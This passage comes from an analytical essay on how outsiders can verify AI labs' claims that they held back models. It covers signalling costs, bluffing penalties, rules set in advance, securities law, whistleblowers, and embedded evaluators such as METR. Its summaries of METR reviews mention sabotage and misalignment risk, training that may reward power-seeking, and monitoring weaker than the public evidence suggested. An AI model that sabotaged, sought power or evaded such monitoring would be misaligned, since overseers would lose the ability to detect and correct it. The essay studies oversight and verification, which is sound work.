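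Legal risk is harder to separate from safety because the same danger can raise both concerns. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear of losing billions to a similar order. A lab might hold a model back because it feared the government but tell the public that it was worried about hackers, and both reasons could be real. The lab's legal advice would show which worry came first, but such advice is normally confidential, so the lab would have to choose to disclose it.

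### Why a delay is a poor signal

People often argue that a delay must be sincere because it is expensive. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence worked out when this kind of argument is valid, using education as his example.

Suppose employers can't see who is skilled. A skilled worker is worth 2 to them and an unskilled worker is worth 1. Studying for y years costs an unskilled worker y but a skilled worker only y/2, because studying comes more easily to the skilled. Employers decide to pay 2 to anyone with at least y* years of study and 1 to everyone else. Studying raises anyone's pay by 1, so:

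- an unskilled worker won't bother if y* > 1
- a skilled worker will study if y*/2 < 1, which means y* < 2

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if the studying teaches nothing useful. Meeting the requirement is a costly signal, which works because it is less of a burden for the honest sender than for the bluffer.

A delay costs a lab that has a new model more than a lab that is bluffing, so the bluffer has the better reason to announce one. Lab A gives up perhaps $300 million a month by waiting, or $1.8 billion over six months, less whatever customers spend later instead. Lab B has no new model, so it can announce a six-month delay for nothing. If a reputation for caution is worth $200 million to each lab, Lab B gains $200 million from the announcement, while Lab A would never delay for the reputation alone.

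Proof of possession makes the signal informative again. If verifiers give no credit until a lab has shown that it has a strong model ready to sell, Lab B has to build one first, and delaying its release would then cost Lab B about as much as it costs Lab A. The model must be ready to sell because a lab whose model is strong but too expensive to run also loses little by waiting.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points, and Johnson quotes the company's description of its recent holds as "costly delays". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious.

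The cost of the six-week training delay can be roughly estimated from Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. Six weeks of that is $7.7 billion, but Anthropic went on selling its existing models, so it loses only what the next model would have added. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10 per cent, getting it six weeks late costs about $770 million in sales. That is a lot of money, but small next to the $131 billion Anthropic has on hand. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and Anthropic's internal forecast would be much better.

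The staff and computing a lab diverts to safety are better evidence of its motive than the delay alone. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from its model-building teams to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. A lab that delayed for safety ought to spend the time and money on safety, and an auditor could check this against staff lists and computing records. However, a lab gives up little by moving people if the delay has left them with nothing to do, so the auditor should also check whether they go back as soon as training restarts.

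### When bluffing doesn't pay

Verifiers can also make false claims expensive. Let B be what a lab gains from a false restraint claim, p the chance that someone exposes it, and F the penalty if they do. Bluffing doesn't pay when

p × F > B

If B is $200 million and the penalty F is $1 billion, p has to be above 20 per cent. If F is only $400 million, p has to be above 50 per cent.

This assumes the lab keeps its gain even when it is caught. If it also loses the gain when caught, it expects to make (1 − p)B − pF, which is negative when p is greater than B / (B + F). With the original figures, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent.

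Delay makes a penalty less of a deterrent. If managers discount the future at 10 per cent a year, a $1 billion penalty five years away is equivalent to $621 million today. The chance of exposure then has to be above 32 per cent to deter bluffing. Managers who expect to leave before the penalty arrives may care even less.

B may also be much larger than $200 million. If Lab A were a listed company worth $200 billion, a claim that lifted its shares by 1 per cent would be worth $2 billion to its shareholders. With a 20 per cent chance of exposure, the penalty would then have to exceed $10 billion.

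Nobody knows the true values of p, F and B for any real lab, but the condition still shows what would deter false claims. The registers, chip records and audits that can prove a claim true also raise p, the chance of exposure, for a false one. Even a large penalty does little to deter a lab if p is close to zero.

### Rules set in advance

A lab can make it much easier to judge whether it would otherwise have released a model by publishing a rule before it knows what that model can do. Suppose that in January Lab A promises to hold back any model that scores above 70 on a hacking test until its safeguards block 99 per cent of attacks. Its last two models scored 40 and 55, and it released both on time. The March model scores 78, and Lab A holds it back, as the rule requires. The earlier launches show that Lab A releases models when its rule allows. High serving costs are unlikely to be the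 real reason for the hold, because the model would have had to cross the threshold by coincidence just when the lab needed an excuse.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, includes a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this level roughly as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a broad goal. OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework then required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

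This is better evidence than a hold that no one could have predicted from a rule. It would be stronger if someone other than OpenAI had judged whether Astra met the definition, because "cannot rule out" gives the company a lot of discretion.

From outside, a model that a government has shut down looks the same as one that a lab has paused. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about the June suspension of Anthropic's models, argues that a governed pause applies to building the next model, starts before release, and follows a rule that the lab accepted beforehand. A government order to shut down a model after launch meets none of these conditions.

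Anthropic's November delay meets the first two, but it is hard to link to a rule set in advance. Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no safety or security incident had triggered it. Anthropic may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but outsiders can't measure that satisfaction, so they won't be able to tell whether the company has kept to its own condition.

A rule also loses force if the lab can rewrite it. Both companies have revised theirs in ways that bear on pausing.

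| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define the tests for its next safety level before it builds models at the current one | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups |
| April 2025 | OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | The wider level of risk would already have changed |
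| May 2025 | Anthropic stops requiring its third-level security standard to protect against malicious insiders | Stolen models are not the main danger at that level |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause whatever its rivals do | A lone pause could leave the least careful labs in front |
| April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may pause in cases its policy doesn't list | Clarification |
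| July 2026 | Anthropic says AI-driven research doesn't cross its threshold if overall progress stays steady | The threshold should capture a dramatic speed-up, which is hard to define |

The February change matters most. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under the old policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that crossed a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. One executive said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

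Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, still promises delays in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs.

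These promises are narrow. "Highly capable" means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic itself decides whether a model qualifies. It also has to judge what its rivals have in private, and it admits in the policy that it often won't know. Because the leading labs are only months apart, the first promise would probably lapse soon after it took effect.

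Anthropic's reason for the change is serious, but a promise that depends on private beliefs about competitors is nearly useless for showing what the lab would otherwise have done. Anthropic could release or withhold the same model and say it had followed the policy either way.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that they can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. This arrangement is a real check, but the policy requires no notice period, so Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

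A lab could fix this by promising that a weaker rule applies only to models whose training starts at least 90 days after the rule is published. It should also keep every old version of its rules. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) does something similar for the company's safety goals, preserving the wording and target date of each goal that the company has finished or substantially changed.

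Verifiers should judge a hold by the rule in force when it began, so that a lab gets no credit for keeping a rule it wrote after the hold began. OpenAI announced on 18 August, during the Astra hold, that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It will decide that same month whether to extend its training delay.

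### What the law adds

US law already punishes some false claims of restraint. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. To win a case, the FTC has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, but it doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. A lab's false claim that it holds back dangerous models might count as deceptive if customers chose the lab for its caution. The link to customers' choices is less clear when the model was never on sale.

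The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. The agency's power to demand documents and testimony may matter more, because it can obtain minutes and messages that a lab would never publish. A lab that is thinking of inventing a safety reason for a delay has to consider the risk that the agency will read them. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly asking for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. The inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing and may never address restraint claims.

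Securities law has applied more directly to Anthropic since its shares began trading in November. Investors can sue if they lost money because the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that matters to the share price. The rule also covers half-truths, so "We delayed training for safety" could be misleading if the company left out that its data centre wasn't ready. The jump in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement would help investors argue that the statement mattered.

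A listed company has some legal protection for forecasts and plans if it gives proper warnings, so "we expect to resume in January" carries less legal risk than "we have stopped". Verifiers should therefore prefer statements about what a lab has already done.

Anthropic's share prospectus falls under a stricter rule, which can make the company liable to buyers for a serious false statement even if nobody intended to deceive. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors sue companies for warning them too little and hardly ever for warning them too much, so Anthropic still risks little by publishing a frightening list. The State of AI is therefore only half right to argue that such warnings used to carry little risk for Anthropic, and were even good marketing, but now carry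 legal weight.

A statement that could cost the company money is more informative. On Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus says Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and expects to lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI research. Five weeks later, it delayed a training run by six weeks. Either the company accepted a cost it had told investors not to expect, or it considered the delay too short to count as slowing down.

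Lawsuits alone may not deter a bluff. If Lab A's false claim costs investors $2 billion when the truth comes out, and the lab settles for a tenth of that, it pays $200 million. This equals the gain in the earlier example, so the settlement would only cancel the gain, even if exposure were certain. The larger penalties are probably lost customers, departing staff and rivals who no longer believe anything the lab says.

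### Staff who can contradict the lab

All of these penalties depend on someone finding out, and the people most likely to know are the lab's own staff. If each person who knows that a claim is false has an independent 1 per cent chance of saying so, 23 people are enough to raise p above the 20 per cent in the earlier example, and 200 people raise it to 87 per cent. Anthropic promises in its policy to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, so it would have difficulty telling the public one thing about a model's dangers and its staff another.

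Staff don't decide independently whether to speak. They may like their colleagues, own shares that would fall if they spoke, or fear a lawsuit over trade secrets. The same motive may keep all of them quiet, so their silence is weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

The law protects staff of a listed company from retaliation if they report securities fraud, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission can pay an informant 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in a successful case where the penalties exceed $1 million. Anthropic also promises anonymous channels for reporting breaches of its policy, and no non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. But an employee who says that the lab had no customers for the capability is not obviously raising a safety concern. Labs should extend the promise to anyone who disputes the stated reason for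 a delay.

Critics who have left a lab can be especially good witnesses, because a point in its favour is more credible from them than from an executive. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI safety in 2026 and spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Yet Coxon described the safety work there as sincere, though hard to protect while competitors kept moving, according to The State of AI. But the remark concerns the company's general motives, not any particular delay.

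The best witnesses to a planned launch may be the staff who would have prepared for it, rather than safety researchers. Sales staff know what they promised customers, finance staff know what they forecast, and the engineers who run the servers know whether they were preparing for a launch. A verifier who could pick a few of them at random and interview each in private might learn a good deal by asking what they were working on in the first week of April.

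## Letting outside evaluators check

Someone outside Lab A has to choose those staff and question them. Suppose 60 people would have worked on the April launch, and six of them know it was never going to happen. If Lab A picks the people to interview, the evaluator may meet none of the six. An evaluator who picks ten people at random has a 68 per cent chance of interviewing at least one of the six, and picking 20 raises the chance to 92 per cent. The six may still lie, but they would have to do so without knowing what their colleagues had said.

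An outside evaluator can also find out what records mean. A hash shows that a file existed and a chip's log shows that a job ran, but neither shows what the job was for. The evaluator can ask the engineer who submitted the job, ask a teammate the same question, and request a document that nobody thought to commit to in March. Lab A can also show the evaluator documents it would never publish, such as customer contracts and research plans, and the evaluator can publish a conclusion without revealing what they contain.

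The drawback of using an outside evaluator is that readers have to trust the evaluator's conclusion, whereas anyone can check a hash. How much they should trust it depends largely on what the lab let the evaluator see.

### Four levels of access

An evaluator who has only Lab A's public statements can do little more than any careful reader. Such statements are more useful for undermining a claim than for supporting one. For example, Anthropic's own account of Model 2 makes clear that staff used the model heavily, so nobody could credibly claim that it went unused.

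An evaluator who can send questions to the model can confirm a minimum level of ability. If the tests take place in March, the evaluator also becomes an outside witness to the date, and Lab A can't arrange for such a witness afterwards. METR has done many tests of this kind with developers' cooperation, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September among the latest. However, in *Position*, a paper on external evaluation, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) warn that a lab could swap one version of a model for another between the test and the launch. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, and Lab A's hash of the March weights would serve as one. The model's answers still don't show who else was using it or when the lab meant to launch it.

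Unredacted reports and staff interviews can show what the lab planned and why it changed its plans. An evaluator can compare the board minutes with the revenue forecast and ask the finance staff about any mismatch. But the lab decides which documents to hand over, and an evaluator who visits for two weeks in September can't see how the chips were used in May.

An evaluator that stays in the lab long-term can choose what to look at and when. If it arrived before 8 April, it saw the preparations for the launch before anyone had a reason to stage them, and it could sit in on the board meeting. It can also read a random sample of the access log each week and ask about entries while people still remember them. It would probably miss a copy of the model running on rented chips, so it also needs the chip and network records.

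The table gives a rough rating of how well each level of access supports each part of a restraint claim.

| Access | Capability existed | As strong as stated | No other use | Would have released | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Weak | Weak | None | Weak | Weak |
| Model queries | Strong, if the tests took place in March | Strong for a minimum | None | None | None |
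| Unredacted reports and interviews | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Continuing presence | Strong | Strong for a minimum | Moderate, or strong with chip records | Strong, if it began before the decision | Moderate |

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in their paper *Frontier AI Auditing*. The levels rank audits by how much confidence they can justify. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, close to the best current practice. Level 4 is continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the lab tried to deceive the auditor, and it could support an international treaty. A regulator with its own legal powers might act on a Level 1 audit of Lab A, but a rival that stands to lose its market would want an audit much closer to Level 4.

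### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best record of what deep access yields in practice. In those reports Anthropic assesses whether its models might cause a catastrophe, not whether the company has held anything back, but an evaluator of Lab A would face the same difficulties over access and secrecy.

The pilot, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review of it by an internal team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier internal ruling on Opus 4's abilities. METR then asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews with key employees, including whether anyone on the staff had blown the whistle about the report.

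METR also had Anthropic complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR expected its conclusion to rest on. This would suit Lab A well because the evaluator can't search for every possible secret use of the March model, but it can ask a named manager to confirm in writing that nobody ran the model outside the logged machines. If that turns out to be false, the manager has lied, which is much harder to explain away than a gap in a report.

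Anthropic cut some passages from the public version and asked METR to comment on the cuts. METR applied four tests:

- how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

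METR found the redactions small and reasonable, but recommended that Anthropic summarise some hidden evidence about how much Opus 4 differed from an earlier model. Anthropic then added to the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power. Readers didn't get the figure, but they knew what kind of evidence METR had relied on.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but its staff acknowledged that they had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that their methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. This is a bigger problem for restraint claims than for risk reports, because the main question about a restraint claim is whether the lab is telling the truth.

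For its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had cut and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. Anthropic had marked one cut as protecting intellectual property, but METR said the passage contained none and was only commercially sensitive.

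Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's worries and added to others. METR had recorded a significant doubt about whether the company's training rewarded models for seeking power, but reduced it to a minor one after Anthropic shared more results. Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4.6 was probably as safe as its predecessor because the two were much alike, but private details of the changes in training made METR doubt that they were similar enough. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment had problems with its method and had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

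METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A held-back model has no record of public use, so Lab A's evaluator would have less evidence for its conclusion.

METR (2026) was harsher in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks from automated AI research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing, among other things. The report had no marked redactions for METR to comment on, but METR pointed out that it relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published. A report without redactions therefore may not give readers the whole case.

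On 20 October METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, was low in July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of the company's training or safeguards. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

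Two more documents followed on 5 November. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A lab and an outside evaluator can evidently disagree about whether the lab's own rule applies to the same models. If Lab A uses a rule to decide whether to hold back or release a model, an evaluator should say whether it would have made the same decision.

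The other document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public could therefore read METR's conclusions but not examine the main evidence for them. METR said much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one reading, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it.

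The private evidence sometimes helped Anthropic and sometimes hurt it, so readers can't tell from a redaction whether the missing text would have strengthened or weakened the claim. The evaluator can tell them without revealing the text. For each important passage that Lab A removes, the evaluator should state in the certificate whether it made the claim more or less credible, and whether by a little or a lot.

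### Evaluators inside the lab

Most of these reviews began with a report that Anthropic had already written. In September 2026, as part of his call for the industry to slow down, Amodei committed Anthropic to more continuous review by a team of embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pace AI development and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

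Bank supervisors have much more power than Anthropic's evaluators, who are there at Anthropic's invitation and can't order it to do anything. At the largest American banks, government examiners work on site all year, and the bank can't make them leave. The law entitles them to see the bank's records, and a banker who knowingly lies to them can go to prison. The agencies they work for can order a bank to change its conduct.

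Even powerful supervisors can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. An evaluator of a restraint claim has an easier task in this respect, because it only has to find out whether Lab A did what it said and report the answer, without having to make Lab A do anything.

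Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work. The company was also using the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people from METR received company equipment and workspace. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

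*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, while EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require some redactions. Both can be true, as in the November assessment, where METR published its conclusions but Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind them. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended on them. These terms would apparently let METR tell the public if Anthropic broke a promise, but METR might not be able to show how it knew.

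Other labs made a looser promise on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a deliberately light one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

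Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the companies' boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). That review gives directors less excuse for not knowing that a public claim is false. But directors answer to the shareholders who gain from a flattering claim, so their review can't replace publishing the reports.

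Before the accord, several labs had let outsiders in for particular projects. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US government for testing before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. These projects covered a few weeks or a particular model, so they couldn't have shown what a lab did with a held-back model over six months.

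Judging by their titles, none of the publications METR listed up to 5 November 2026 certifies that a lab delayed a model or stopped a training run. They cover risk assessments, tests of models and monitoring, and investigations of incidents. Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, more than six weeks after it had announced METR's access. It could ask METR to confirm whether a run was ready to start, when pretraining stopped and what the chips did instead. A short statement from METR on those three points would support the claim more than anything else Anthropic could publish. METR may already have access to much of the evidence, because Anthropic names compute and training information as examples of what it can't publish and therefore opens to evaluators.

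### Permission, money and friends

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges argues that METR is not meaningfully independent and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

Only a law could fully prevent a lab from removing its evaluators. In November, Amodei listed embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Until such a law exists, a lab can make removing them embarrassing for itself. Lab A could promise to announce within a week whenever it ends or narrows an evaluator's access, and to let the evaluator publish its own account of why. If the evaluator left in June and Lab A went on claiming restraint until October, outsiders would know to discount the claim for those four months.

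The shortage of staff matters less than it seems. Six people can't watch a company with thousands of employees, but a few hundred random checks will usually catch a false record unless such records are rare. The evaluators also need technical skill. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes, which took her remarks from TechCrunch.

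METR is more financially independent than an ordinary auditor, whose client pays for the audit. It runs on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it has little financial need to please a lab. But it uses a large amount of free model access from the companies it evaluates, for its engineering and research as well as its evaluations. A lab that resented a bad review could withdraw this access and make METR's other work harder.

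Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits that standard less clearly than METR does. In December 2025, Accenture announced a joint business group with Anthropic and plans to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but the people who run the partnership have an interest in Anthropic's reputation, so a certificate from Accenture should mention the partnership.

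Friendships between evaluators and lab staff are harder to regulate. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it lists in its reports any conflicts it can't remove. But few people can judge a frontier training run, and most of them have worked with one another. If the rules excluded everyone with a friend at a lab, the remaining evaluators might miss things that an insider would spot at once.

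Evaluators may also hope to work for the lab one day. Other professions deal with this by imposing waiting periods. In the United States, an accounting firm can't audit a company if the company's finance chief worked on its audit at the firm within the past year, and senior bank examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. Lab A could agree not to hire its evaluators for a year or two after they finish. It could also appoint two teams, choosing one itself and letting a regulator or even a rival choose the other. The two teams might share some blind spots, but they probably wouldn't have the same personal ties.

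### Secrets and deadlines

An evaluator who knows a lab's secrets is a target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and run up a large bill. In May, others had probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

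METR also limits what its own people know. In February, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules protect the lab, but they could also stop an evaluator from correcting the lab's false statements. For example, Lab A might tell the public that it has no model stronger than the March one when the evaluator has spent a month testing a stronger one and has promised not to reveal that it exists. The contract should therefore let the evaluator publicly contradict, without giving details, any false statement by the lab that falls within the scope of the evaluator's work.

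The evaluator has secrets of its own. Bucknall and colleagues set out the conflict formally. Let P be what one side wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other side, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator needs to read Lab A's training log, which Lab A wants to hide. The evaluator also wants to hide which weeks of the log it finds suspicious, but Lab A's security team needs to know which files an outsider is opening.

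Bucknall and colleagues find that current methods rarely protect the evaluator. For example, OpenAI's o3 model took the ARC-AGI reasoning test using only a "semi-private" set of questions. The test's organisers withheld their fully secret set because anything they sent to the model passed through OpenAI's computers. Evaluators who work on a lab's equipment have a similar problem. Using the lab's laptops reduces the risk that secrets will leak from the evaluator's systems, but the lab could in principle see every search the evaluator makes and every file they open.

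A lab that knows what an evaluator suspects can prepare an explanation, so Lab A should commit to its records before the evaluator looks at any of them. The evaluator can then ask for 20 files when it needs only one, to hide which one matters. When the evaluator tests a model, trusted execution environments like those in the British pilot with Anthropic can protect both sides' secrets. Nobody has a comparable tool for hiding what an interviewer is trying to find out, although good interviewers have always been able to hide some of it by asking about other things first.

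Evaluators are also short of time. Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, said in July 2026 that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes get as little as five days (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*). This is one evaluator's account, but his explanation, that companies are racing to ship, is plausible. In five days an evaluator can run standard tests but has little chance to investigate an odd result or improve its elicitation.

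A lab that claims restraint has no such excuse. Lab A held its model for six months after the planned launch, so giving an evaluator only the last five days would be its own choice. When the evaluator arrives matters more than how many days they get. An evaluator who arrives in September can test the model thoroughly but has missed the launch preparations and the board meeting. Lab A should bring the evaluator in before training ends, when nobody yet knows whether there will be anything to hold back.

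### A certificate for Lab A

A certificate that Lab A "acted responsibly" would be of little use, because readers couldn't tell which parts of the claim the auditor had checked. Accountants deal with this by offering two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to say that, in their opinion, a statement is right. For limited assurance, they say only that they found nothing to suggest it is wrong. Lab A's auditor could choose between the two for each part of the claim, depending on what it was able to see.

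The certificate might read as follows.

> Lab A says that it had a strong model on 1 March, planned to release it on 15 April, and held it back until 15 October because of safety concerns, using it in the meantime only for safety tests and declared fixes. The auditor's team of four, paid by an independent fund, worked inside the lab from 20 March to 15 October. One of them worked for Lab A until three years ago. The auditor has reasonable assurance that the model existed on 1 March and was at least as strong as Lab A said. The hash of the March weights matches the one in the public register, and the model solved 63 of 100 hard problems in the auditor's own tests, compared with the 60 that Lab A had reported. The auditor gives no opinion on the model's maximum ability. It found no undeclared use of the model, but gives only limited assurance on this point. It drew 300 of the 2.1 million logged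 requests at random and questioned the staff responsible, and all 300 were safety tests or declared fixes. It is therefore 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of logged requests had another purpose, which still leaves room for about 21,000. Chip and power records account for 98.8 per cent of the lab's declared capacity. The auditor did not see the work behind the other 1.2 per cent, about 6.6 million chip-hours, which could have supported a distillation job but, if the chips ran at the declared efficiency, not a training run of 10^25 operations. It also did not see anything at first hand before 20 March, any chips that Lab A owned or rented without declaring them, or the legal advice that the board received. It did see the launch plan, two customer contracts that the customers confirmed, and the board meeting of 8 April, and it interviewed 20 randomly chosen members of staff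 alone. It has reasonable assurance that Lab A would have released the model in the spring and that the directors' stated concern about safety was genuine, but it can't say whether legal worries alone would have stopped the launch. Lab A's last ten launches were 40 days late on average, so the decision to hold back probably explains about 143 of the 183 days. Lab A could remove trade secrets from this certificate but could not change its conclusions. It removed two passages, one about the cost of serving the model, which made the auditor slightly less confident that Lab A would have released it in the spring, and one about the layout of the data centre, which made no difference.

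## Choosing what to disclose, to whom and when

Lab A's certificate would come out in October, when the model is already on sale. By then its rivals would have gone six months without the certificate while deciding whether to slow down. Lab A could release evidence sooner, but any evidence that convinces a rival that the March model exists would also convince it that such a model can be built.

### Evidence that helps a competitor

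The better Lab A's evidence that it has a capability, the more likely that evidence is to speed up a competitor Lab A hoped to slow down. Suppose a rival could spend $100 million trying to build the same capability, which would be worth $1 billion to it. The rival thinks the attempt has a 5 per cent chance of working, so the expected value is $50 million, less than the cost, and it doesn't try. Then Lab A proves that it has the capability. The rival raises its estimate to 60 per cent, which makes the expected value $600 million, and starts work. A rumour might have raised the estimate only to 8 per cent, and the expected value of $80 million would still have been less than the cost.

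This problem mainly affects the first two parts of a restraint claim, that the capability existed and that it was as strong as stated. Chip records can show that Lab A isn't using the model, and they need not reveal what the model can do. The danger also depends on how much the lab reveals.

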